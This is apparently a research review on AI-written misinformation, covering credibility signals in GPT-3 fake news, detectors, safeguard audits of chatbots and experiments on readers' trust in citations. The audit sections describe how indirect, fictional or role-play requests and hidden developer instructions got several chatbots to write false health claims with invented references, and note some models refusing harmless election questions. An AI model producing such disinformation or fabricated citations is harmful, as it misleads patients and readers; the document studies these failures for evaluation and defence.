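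The choice of human texts also affects the result. More than half of the news stories in the original collection came from Poynter, a journalism institute that gathers fact-checks. Some of these are short descriptions of a rumour. One describes a photo of a couple embracing, which people had shared, claiming it showed two Italian doctors who had died of COVID-19. GPT-3 turned this into an announcement of the doctors' deaths, with condolences to their families. The comparison here is between a fact-checker's note and an imitation of a news report.

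The figures in the table support this explanation. Only four human-written news items contained testimonial evidence, compared with 11 human-written posts, although real news articles normally quote authorities more than posts do. The news items also mentioned photos, videos or documents three times as often as the posts did, as one would expect from notes about viral images.

Length may also have contributed. Most of the human items printed in the paper are shorter than GPT-3's average of 90 words, and the one about steam has only 17. A longer text has more room for a statistic, an affiliation and a caveat. A fairer test would compare GPT-3's news items with complete human-written fake news articles of the same length.

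### How later papers describe the study

Hussain and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' study for the wording of misinformation requests, but the study measured the texts GPT-3 produced. Zhou and colleagues wrote all 500 prompts themselves from a fixed set of elements, so their study doesn't show how other people word their requests. Elsewhere, Hussain and colleagues correctly describe it as research on model-generated misinformation.

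Other papers overstate the results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) says that the features Zhou and colleagues found make misinformation more credible. Zhou and colleagues thought so too, but they did not ask any readers to judge the texts. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) says that AI-made fake news often raised doubts without proper evidence, but many of the doubts in GPT-3's texts were ordinary caveats, such as a statement that the police had not identified a man.

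"Research" and "experts" were among the words most typical of GPT-3's texts, and the requests that GPT-3.5 wrote for Hussain and colleagues used similar vocabulary. Both results may reflect how OpenAI's models of that period wrote about disputed health claims.

### Comparisons with other kinds of text

The result is reversed in very short texts. *Lying Blindly* (Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva, 2024) compared 282 human-written claims about the war in Ukraine, mostly false and found through fact-checks, with 564 claims by GPT-3.5. Both sets averaged about 20 tokens per claim, so length could not explain the differences. The human claims contained more numbers, references to time and quotations. GPT-3.5 never mentioned an individual, even indirectly as "the president", and never referred to a photo or video. Instead, it tended to say that one side's action had caused some result.

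This may be partly because GPT-3.5 had little information about the war, since the researchers gave it only a topic and the war began after its training data ended. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are specific enough to check, which would make the human-written set look more detailed. Even so, the result shows that models don't always use more credibility signals than people do.

Models also add numbers when they aren't asked for misinformation. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues had six models continue *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words. The models used more numbers than the journalists had. The articles were published after the models' release, so many of those numbers must have been guesses. This suggests that the statistics in GPT-3's fake news came at least partly from a general tendency of models to add numbers when writing news.

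The same habit can introduce errors into real newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that a detector had classified as AI-written and 100 that it had classified as human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors included made-up quotations and incorrect statistics, both of which can make an article seem more credible.

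How researchers obtain a model's text also affects how closely it resembles human writing. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had a small model, Qwen3 8B, write replies on X in the style of real users. They then trained it further on 5,000 examples, which brought its replies closer to human ones on all four of their measures, in both English and German. In English, similarity in grammar and in the kinds of names mentioned rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. These were ordinary political replies, but the result suggests that studies that only prompt a model, as Zhou and colleagues did, may overestimate how different AI-written misinformation has to be, since a propagandist could train a model on false posts written by people.

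Recent studies have tested newer models than GPT-3, but on somewhat different questions. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compares the style of persuasive texts by people with that of texts by Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using measures such as the share of distinct words. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), a benchmark for fake news detectors, is more relevant because it builds some of its false stories in steps, one of which adds invented organisations and professionals but leaves the main claim unchanged. By comparing each of these stories before and after this step, researchers could isolate the effect of the added authority, which they can't do with Zhou and colleagues' pairs.

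Repeating the original coding with current models would be useful. Many of them can search the web, so they could attach a real study to a false claim where GPT-3 had to make one up. A coder who recorded only whether a text cites a source would miss this change.

### Model answers and Reddit posts

Hussain and colleagues compared false answers from models with health misinformation on Reddit. They sent 109 requests three times to each of Llama 3.1-8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-3.5, for a total of 981 answers. They conclude that both the models' answers and the Reddit posts relied on fake sources and were written to appear credible. The models' answers did so through structured arguments, while the Reddit posts relied more on personal experience, sometimes combined with a fake source.

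This contrast is plausible, but the paper gives no counts for it. The researchers had also told the models to sound authoritative, which discourages personal stories. Models can evidently write anecdotes when the genre calls for them, since GPT-3's posts in Zhou and colleagues' study used personal experience or opinion as evidence somewhat more often than human posts did (25.00% against 16.67%).

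The Reddit posts have problems as well. Gemini decided which posts in two of the three Reddit sources contained misinformation, and it sometimes mistook personal experiences for false medical claims. In one source, the researchers judged that 9 of the 88 posts Gemini flagged were not misinformation, and four of these described people's own experiences with medication. Such errors would make Reddit misinformation look more anecdotal than it is.

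The third source supplied 631 of the 791 misinformation posts. A list of the forums they came from puts 305 of them under the labels "gpt35", "gpt4" and "vicuna", which are names of language models. The paper doesn't explain these labels. If models wrote those posts, almost two-fifths of the supposedly human misinformation was synthetic.

The researchers also trained classifiers to sort the texts by the words and phrases in them.

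| What the classifier had to tell apart | Best accuracy in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Models' misinformation and accurate Reddit posts | 99.3% |
| Models' misinformation and Reddit misinformation | 99.0% |
| Accurate Reddit posts and Reddit misinformation | 86.5% |

The classifiers could distinguish the models' misinformation from false Reddit posts almost as well as from accurate ones, so they had probably learned to recognise the models' answers rather than falsehood. When all the texts came from Reddit, and the classifiers could no longer use the source as a clue, accuracy fell to 86.5%.

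Even recognising the models' answers was easier than it would be in practice. Every answer was about one of three claims, so many could be identified by words such as "colloidal silver". The models also answered every request several times, so the training data would have contained near-copies of the test answers unless the researchers put all the answers to a request in the same set. Researchers would need to include accurate answers by the same models on the same topics to find out whether a classifier can recognise synthetic misinformation.

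### How well people and programs detect it

Zhou and colleagues tested a program that had won a 166-team competition for detecting fake news about COVID-19. It caught 498 of 500 pieces of misinformation written by humans and 473 of 500 written by GPT-3, a statistically significant difference.

The test contained no true texts. A program that called everything misinformation would have had a recall of 1.0 on both sets, so recall alone is a poor measure of how useful a detector is. The program had also learned from one of the collections that supplied the human texts. It may have done worse on GPT-3's texts because they were less like its training data, not because they were more deceptive.

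Of the 27 GPT-3 texts that the program missed, 21 (78%) named an authority, such as the government or the World Health Organization. This doesn't show whether naming an authority helps misinformation escape detection, because Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the 473 texts that the program caught also named one. That share could be high too, since "government" was among the words most typical of GPT-3's texts. If it were also 78%, the missed texts would be no more likely to name an authority than the caught ones.

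Another reason for doubt is that GPT-3 included far more experts and credentials in its news items than in its posts. If these signals had caused the misses, the program should have missed more news items than posts, but it missed 13 of 250 news items and 14 of 250 posts. Some of the misses may not have been mistakes, because GPT-3 occasionally produced text that contradicted the claim in its prompt, and a detector would be right to pass such a text.

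*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) provides better evidence of what makes AI-written misinformation hard to detect. Chen and Shu had ChatGPT produce three versions of false stories by human writers: a plain paraphrase, a rewrite in a calm and serious style, and a news article based on the opening sentences. Ten people recruited online and several language models, including GPT-4, then judged whether stories were factual. The table shows how often they recognised a story as false.

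| Version of the story | People, political stories | GPT-4, political stories | GPT-4, COVID-19 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 40.7% | 48.6% | 52.7% |
| Paraphrase | 38.4% | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| Rewrite in a serious style | 24.2% | 34.8% | 46.5% |
| News article from the opening sentences | 21.4% | 22.0% | 27.5% |

A language model wrote all three new versions, but people recognised the paraphrases almost as often as the originals, so machine authorship alone made little difference. People recognised the misinformation much less often when the model changed the style or wrote a news article. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 added most of its credibility signals to news, although Chen and Shu did not measure whether such signals caused the drop.

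The pattern does not hold for every subject. GPT-4 identified under 6% of false celebrity stories in both the originals and ChatGPT's versions, and did slightly better on ChatGPT's. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its success on the COVID-19 stories to 81.0% for the originals and 52.7% for the news articles. This test, too, contained only false stories, so the lower scores could mean that people and models were worse at telling true from false, or merely that they were more likely to rate anything that reads like news as true.

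Tests that include true information can separate these explanations. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compares language models' credibility ratings for genuine information and misinformation. For archived claims, three models rated genuine information 2.09 to 2.43 points higher. For generated content, the gap was only 0.38 and 0.61 points for the two models that rated both kinds. The models were evidently much worse at telling true from false in the generated set. However, the paper warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of generation.

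Detecting machine authorship works badly as a warning sign of misinformation in short texts. When Heppell and colleagues tested detectors on their claims about Ukraine, one labelled every claim as human-written. Another correctly labelled all of GPT-3.5's claims as machine-written, but mislabelled 90% of the human ones. Knowing that a machine wrote a claim also does not show whether it is true.

Training text also affects how well misinformation detectors work. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) cites research in which detectors trained on human-written articles caught some synthetic misinformation, while detectors trained on synthetic text did less well on human-written misinformation. One alternative is to check the claim as well as its wording. *ZoFia* (2025) describes a system in which one language model examines features such as emotional language and reported speech,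 while another plays a subject expert and consults outside information. Such checks can reveal that an article cites a nonexistent study, even when the article is convincing.

### What this means for source checklists

Many guides to spotting misinformation tell readers to look for sources, evidence and other points of view. Zhou and colleagues took the features they coded largely from one such guide, by the journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel. Since GPT-3's texts had more of these features than the human-written ones, the researchers conclude that checklists may no longer be enough to spot misinformation.

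The problem is greatest for news. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 11.67% of the human-written false news items established their sources' credibility, compared with 38.33% of GPT-3's. The study included no true items, but if we assume for illustration that 80% of true news items do the same, finding credentials in a news item would multiply the odds that it is true by about 7 (80 ÷ 11.67) when the false items are human-written, and by only about 2 when they are GPT-3's. For posts, the signal would hardly change, because GPT-3 and the human writers established credibility about equally often.

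Missing credentials would also be a less reliable warning of GPT-3's misinformation. A reader who rejected every news item without credentials would reject 88% of the human misinformation but only 62% of GPT-3's, along with a fifth of the true items. Mentions of alternatives or uncertainties were almost absent from the human misinformation, so a reader in 2020 might reasonably have taken one as a good sign, but GPT-3 included them in about a fifth of its texts.

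However, the study only partly tests the guide. Kovach and Rosenstiel ask who the sources are and why anyone should believe them. The researchers recorded only whether a text gave information about its sources, not whether the sources were credible. An article that credits a made-up study to a real university would count as establishing its source's credibility, but a reader who asked the university would discover that the study was made up. The results are therefore a reason not to trust a text just because it describes its sources, but they aren't a reason to stop asking Kovach and Rosenstiel's questions.

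A better checklist would tell readers to find the source outside the article and see whether it supports the claim. For the article about clocks and tomatoes, readers would look up Dr Harrow's paper and read what she measured, rather than only noting that the article cites her. This takes longer, but it works equally well on human-written and AI-written misinformation, because a model can add a citation far more easily than it can add the study to a journal's archive.

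## Testing whether models supply false evidence when told to

Many chatbots will write a false health claim and make up studies to support it if someone tells them to. In a November 2025 test of six consumer chatbots, four produced false health content in 60% to 73% of attempts, and the other two never did in 90 attempts each. It is unclear whether asking for references affects how often models comply, because the health audits asked for references, a false claim and a convincing style all at once. Models also invent references when people ask honest questions.

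### How a safeguard audit works

In a safeguard audit, researchers send each harmful request in a new session so that earlier messages can't influence the reply. They score the replies by a written rule. They also repeat requests, because a chatbot's replies are partly random and one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse.

A model that refuses all 90 requests in a test may still comply with later ones. A model that complied with 3.3% of requests would refuse 90 in a row about 5% of the time. Someone who sent that model 30 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one false text.

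The scoring rule can also change the result. Suppose a model writes the newsletter about clocks and tomatoes with three invented references, but adds a last line saying the claim is untrue. Some researchers would count this as a failure because the text is ready to copy, while others would count it as a success because the model corrected the claim.

### Health audits from 2023 to 2025

In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) tested five chatbots in September 2023. They asked each one for 40 blog posts, half claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and half that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40, Google's Bard wrote 37 and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36; Bard and Llama 2 refused the rest. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot each refused all 40 requests, as well as 80 indirect ones that presented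 the task as fiction or gave the model a role.

The researchers also looked at where the safeguards were. ChatGPT and Copilot both used OpenAI's GPT-4, so Microsoft had probably added protection, such as a filter. Claude 2 still refused when the researchers used it through a different website, and Llama 2 wrote false posts on the website they had first used for Claude, so Claude's protection seems to have been in the model itself.

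Twelve weeks later, Copilot wrote the false posts when asked directly. ChatGPT had become stricter and wrote them only in response to indirect requests. The paper gives an overall refusal rate of 5% (7 of 150) for the three chatbots that had complied at first, a figure that seems to exclude ChatGPT's later refusals.

The next audit tested a case in which a chatbot's developer wants false answers and its users do not. Developers who build a chatbot on an existing model can give it standing instructions that users never see. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used such instructions to make five models answer health questions falsely and in a scientific tone. They then asked each model ten questions twice. The questions included whether vaccines are safe and whether garlic works better than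 antibiotics, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*.

Of the 100 answers, 88 were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 cases. The researchers also built a working prototype in OpenAI's public store for customised chatbots, and the University of South Australia (2025) reports that they found tools there already giving out false health information.

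Ashley Hopkins, the study's senior author, stressed in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) that the 88% is not an error rate for ordinary use. Baydili and colleagues add that the result applies only to the model versions and instructions tested.

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) used the 2023 method again in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In late November 2025 they sent 90 requests on six health topics to each of six chatbots, using the public websites and default settings. The table shows how often each chatbot produced false content in this audit and in the first round of the 2023 audit.

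| Chatbot | Direct requests, 2023 | Direct requests, 2025 | Indirect requests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Llama (HuggingChat, later Meta AI) | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

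Researchers need to test more than one kind of request. Gemini complied with nearly all the indirect requests, but an audit with only direct ones would have rated it as safe as Claude and ChatGPT. Copilot did worse than it had in September 2023, so newer models do not always have better safeguards.

The two years are not fully comparable because the 2023 figures cover two topics, the 2025 figures cover six, and the scoring differed. In 2023, 37 of ChatGPT's 40 posts carried a note saying that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor, but Menz and colleagues still counted them as disinformation. The 2026 paper did not count replies that clearly warned that the content was inaccurate. Under that rule, ChatGPT's 2023 score could be anything from 3 to 40, so ChatGPT may have improved less than the table suggests.

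### What the false references look like

The invented references in these audits look like ordinary citations. In the 2023 audit, one of ChatGPT's posts cited a supposed 2021 article in a journal of natural medicine, claiming it had found an alkaline diet better than chemotherapy for cancer, especially for children. In the 2025 study, the hidden instructions called for figures, jargon and invented references credited to real leading journals. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* quotes one example, a supposed 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* that supposedly found a 37% lower sperm concentration in men living near 5G towers.

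In early 2025, Yang, Tian and colleagues asked seven models from DeepSeek and OpenAI for statements supporting doubtful medical claims (*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, 2026). They told the models to include two references from peer-reviewed journals in each statement and to make sure these were genuine, then checked every reference. If a model refused, the researchers tried up to three indirect requests. The models complied with 126 of 350 direct requests (36%) and with another 174 (50%) after indirect ones. They refused throughout in the other 50 cases (14%).

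Of the 600 references in these statements, 336 (56%) did not exist, even though the researchers had asked for genuine ones. Another 51 (8.5%) were real works that did not support the model's claims. The researchers call these "deliberate misattribution", but their check can't show intent. The share of nonexistent references ranged from 39% for a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot to 73% for DeepSeek-V3.

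The remaining 213 references were real and matched the text. Some of the claims were open to debate, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, so a model could cite real studies for them. It would find few for the claim that smoking is healthy. Requests for false claims may produce more invented references simply because there is less to cite.

### Whether asking for references makes a difference

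Each request in the 2023 audit called for a false claim, a scientific style, two journal references, and testimonials from a doctor and a patient. The hidden instructions in the 2025 study called for a similar combination. When a model refuses such a request, researchers can't tell which part led to the refusal. One of Claude 2's refusals included an objection to "misinformation or fake scientific sources", which suggests that asking for invented references can make a refusal more likely. Asking for genuine references might make a refusal less likely, because the request could look like ordinary research.

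Researchers would have to send the same false claim in plain and authoritative styles, with and without the demand for references, to separate these effects. They would also need many more requests than the 2026 audit, which sent each chatbot 30 of each kind. Detecting a rise in false answers from 50% to 60% with the usual statistical standards would take nearly 400 requests with the demand for references and as many without it.

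There appears to be no test of whether models supply false evidence when told to support a false claim. *Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) tested honest questions instead. It asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery, such as the signs of appendicitis, with and without a request for references. Four of the chatbots gave no references unless asked. When asked, they gave some that were invented or irrelevant, with the share ranging from 2% for ChatGPT-5 to 34% for Grok 3. These rates are rough, since Grok 3 gave only about 29 references.

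The other five chatbots, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Perplexity, usually cited sources without being asked and invented no references in either condition. Asking for sources mostly made their reference lists longer. Naser's finding that models give no formal citations unless asked may therefore hold only for models that answer without searching the web.

Naser asked ten models for either recent or classic works. The models fabricated 74.1% of the recent references and 55.0% of the classic ones, and all ten did worse on recent works. This may be because recent papers appear less often in training text. Both rates are well above the 42% for all citations in the study, so they must cover only some of the requests.

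An audit of election disinformation shows that models also comply when nobody asks for references. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, sent 2,200 requests to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. They asked for news article openings and for social media profiles, posts and replies, mostly about false voting rules or accusations against British members of parliament. Only three models refused more than 10% of requests in any part of the test. The models and topics differ too much from those in the health audits for a comparison to show whether asking for references affects compliance.

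About 200 of the requests in the election audit asked only for a profile of an invented resident of a British town, with no false claim, so complying with them was not a failure. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the replies. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 84% of the replies it had labelled as refusals really were refusals.

Williams and colleagues also sent the models 50 harmless questions about elections. Llama 2 and Gemma, two of the models that refused most often, refused some of these too. The health audits report no such comparison, so a chatbot could have got a perfect score in them by refusing to discuss sunscreen at all.

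### References invented in answer to honest questions

A model can write a plausible reference without looking anything up, so fabricated references also appear when nobody wants a false claim. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. Of the papers' 115 references, 54 did not exist, 53 were real but contained errors, and 8 were correct.

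*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, from the same year, reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to a journal that does not exist, so a familiar journal name is very little evidence that an article is real.

The fabrication rate also depends on the topic. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. It fabricated 35 of its 176 references (20%). The share was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. Of the 33 fabricated references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

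In Naser's audit, the share of references that models fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 fabricated 48.8%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites a 2026 benchmark of 13 models in which the range was 14% to 95%.

Searching the web helps but does not solve the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-connected models and research agents gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% were invented, though some of those pages may have existed because the archive is incomplete.

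Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the highest rate and also gave the most web addresses, 113 per question. In a second set of questions, put to newer models, 17.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for healthcare and medicine did not work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include real pages that have since gone offline.

| Study | Models | Invented share of references |
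|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 47% |
| *Fabrication and errors*, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 20% |
| Naser, 2026 | Ten models | 11% to 57% |
| Sidhu and colleagues, 2026 | Nine chatbots, several with web search | 0% to 34% |
| Rao and colleagues, 2026 | Ten models and agents with web search | 3% to 13% (web addresses) |

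Yang and colleagues' audit of doubtful claims found rates of 39% to 73%, higher than most of these, but the ranges overlap. The topics and models also differ, so the comparison can't show that asking for a falsehood makes a model invent more.

Questions that lean towards a false belief fall between honest questions and misinformation requests. In February 2025, researchers put 250 such questions to five chatbots for a study in the journal BMJ Open. The chatbots refused only two, according to BMJ Group, and half of the answers were problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a median score of 40% for the completeness of references.

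### How to check a reference

Checking a reference means finding out whether the work exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim. To find out whether a work existed, Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for its authors and its title, and repeated this in other databases. If they still found nothing, they looked through the journal issue where the article should have been.

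Studies differ on whether an inaccurate reference counts as fabricated. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an actual work, even with the wrong year or page numbers. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, also labels a reference as hallucinated if important details are wrong. GPT-4o's reviews contained 35 untraceable references and 64 real ones with errors. Its fabrication rate is therefore 20% by Linardon and colleagues' definition and could be as high as 56% by *CiteAudit*'s, depending on which errors count as important.

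Programs can do the first two steps quickly. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a free tool that looks up references in three scholarly databases within seconds. Naser used the same three databases and gave each reference a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title match + 20 × author match + 20 × year match

Each match runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 80 or more counts as confirmed. A reference with the right title and year scores 80, so it would pass even if every author's name were wrong. This weakness matters because 21 of the 141 real references in Linardon and colleagues' study had mistakes in the author list.

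Naser tested the method by having a language model with web search look up 225 of the references. All 75 confirmed references in the sample were real, but so were 8 of the 75 that the method had classed as fabricated. Naser calls the published fabrication rates conservative, but such errors would make them too high.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with no database lookup. Given one real and one fabricated reference, it rated the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from models not included in its training data. That is good enough to decide which references to check first. Agreement between models is another clue, since 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real.

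Models can also check their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and whether the archive has a copy. The share of dead links in their answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses had probably never existed, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The tool could not give an answer for 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a website blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept suggesting addresses the tool had already rejected.

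Many invented references get past people who should have checked them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

The last step is the hardest because the checker has to read the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that finds the cited paper, locates the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the claim. The tool found a free full text for 57.6% of references. It located the right passage 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% in complete papers. In a test on eight manuscripts, 71% of its verdicts were correct. If that accuracy applies only to papers the tool can open, it would judge about 41% of all references correctly.

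Checking whether cited works support the text matters a great deal for misinformation. A tool that checked only whether works exist would have caught the 336 invented references in Yang and colleagues' audit but passed the other 264, almost a fifth of which did not support the text that cited them.

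## Experiments on human readers

People trust a chatbot's answer slightly more when it has citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reported that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, although that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Readers find false articles that quote scientists more believable than those that quote activists, but this depends on how much the readers trust science. Correcting AI-written misinformation after people have read it reduces its influence, but the evidence that warning them beforehand helps is weaker.

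### Citations in chatbot answers

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers shortened long answers to three sentences and randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations.

Some people saw relevant citations, which were web pages that Google returned in a search for the text of the answer. GPT-4 had not used these pages to write the answer. Others saw random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about baking. The citations appeared as numbers, and readers had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Apart from the citations and a slightly longer wait for answers that had them, the groups received the same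 treatment.

| Citations per answer | Answers rated | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Readers who saw one or five citations gave significantly higher ratings than readers who saw none, but five citations did not raise ratings more than one did. The gain was small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

These averages combine relevant and random citations. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust. Random ones added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. The researchers say that trust rose even with random citations, but they don't report a test of this gain. Judging by the published standard errors and the group sizes, its standard error is about 0.1, so the gain could easily be due to chance. When people had checked the random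 citations, their trust didn't differ significantly from trust in answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, although some people are more trusting than others. If two ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true standard errors would be nearly twice the published ones. The gain from relevant citations would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

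### Who checks the citations

People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (10%). A check meant hovering over a citation number, which showed the web address but not the page's content. More than half of the people shown five citations checked at least once (59 of 101), compared with a quarter of those shown one (24 of 96). Some of these checks may have been accidental, since the mouse is more likely to pass over a number when there are five of them.

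People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this may be because less trusting readers are more likely to check. If sceptical readers rated every answer 6, trusting readers rated every answer 8, and only the sceptics checked, then checked answers would average 6 and unchecked ones 8, even if checking changed nobody's mind. Ding and colleagues expected a pattern like this, on the theory that people monitor what they distrust. They also found that people who had checked a random citation did not give significantly lower ratings afterwards. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to tell some readers to open the citations and others not to.

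Self-reported trust is also a limited measure. The researchers asked only one question about it, and a person who answers 8 may still want a second opinion before acting. The average rating was 7.7 even without citations, which left little room for improvement. People also chose their own questions and may have known some of the answers. Answers to factual questions were rated 0.37 points higher than others, about the same increase as relevant citations produced. Most importantly, the researchers did not make the answers false, so their experiment can't show whether citations make people believe misinformation.

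### References on identical answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 adults in the United States read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One group of 785 people saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links, so only the references differed between these two groups. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

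References increased trust in the answer and willingness to share it. People trusted answers with a broken, invalid or made-up reference as much as answers with valid references. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are hallucinated. But they replaced only one reference per answer with a faulty one and left any others in place, so readers would probably have noticed only if they followed that link. They made these replacements for only seven of the nine queries, because Google's answers to the other two already contained hallucinated references.

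In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers. Across all the groups that read AI answers, people who trusted the answers more also clicked more, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment, less trusting readers checked more. The measures differ, since some of Li and Aral's groups had no references to click, but the conflicting results are still a reason not to treat checking as a general sign of distrust.

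Li and Aral also tested a form of admitted uncertainty. They coloured some statements orange and told readers that Google had found either conflicting content or no content for them. One version also marked supported statements in green. Both versions lowered trust, and the version with only orange lowered it more. A coloured warning from a search engine differs from a writer's admission of not knowing some detail, so such an admission might still gain trust.

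### Scientists and studies in false articles

*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested how people respond to false claims before chatbots became popular. In the first two experiments, people read that a fictional "Valza virus" came from a government laboratory. In the other two, they read that genetically modified crops cause tumours. One version of each article quoted scientists and described their studies, while the other attributed similar claims to activists. People rated how credible and convincing the article was from 1 to 5.

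Readers rated the scientific version as more believable in all four experiments, by 0.39 to 0.55 points. The pooled effect was 0.43 standard deviations, but it differed greatly between readers. The table gives estimated ratings for readers with high and low trust in science, meaning one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Experiment | High trust, activists | High trust, scientists | Low trust, activists | Low trust, scientists |
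|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, virus | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| 2, virus | 2.83 | 3.48 | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| 3, modified crops | 2.98 | 3.59 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to false claims with scientific content. However, readers with high trust never believed the scientific version more than readers with low trust did. Readers with high trust were more sceptical of the activists, and quoting scientists removed much of that scepticism.

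These experiments changed the speakers, the studies and the style of writing together, so any of them could have caused the effect. The experiments also had no version without a source, so they can't rule out that readers rated the activists lower for bias as much as they rated the scientists higher.

The third experiment used text from real websites, which cited a study of tumours in animals that a journal later retracted. People who knew more about research methods were less likely to believe the articles overall. But in this experiment, the scientific version had a clear effect on people who knew a lot about methods and no significant effect on those who knew little. That pattern didn't appear in the first two experiments, so it may not be reliable. It is plausible, though, because a reader who knows that a peer-reviewed experiment is good evidence can still be misled if nobody mentions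 the retraction.

### Experiments that found no effect

An expert's title doesn't always make a claim more persuasive. *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018) describes a magician who pretended to read a volunteer's thoughts in a classroom. Some of the audience thought he was a psychologist and others knew he was a magician. Afterward, people believed more strongly in false psychological principles, such as the idea that someone can read minds from tiny facial expressions. The performer's title made no difference to these beliefs or to how people thought he had done the trick. The performance may have been so convincing that his title hardly mattered. A title might matter more in an article, which has no such demonstration.

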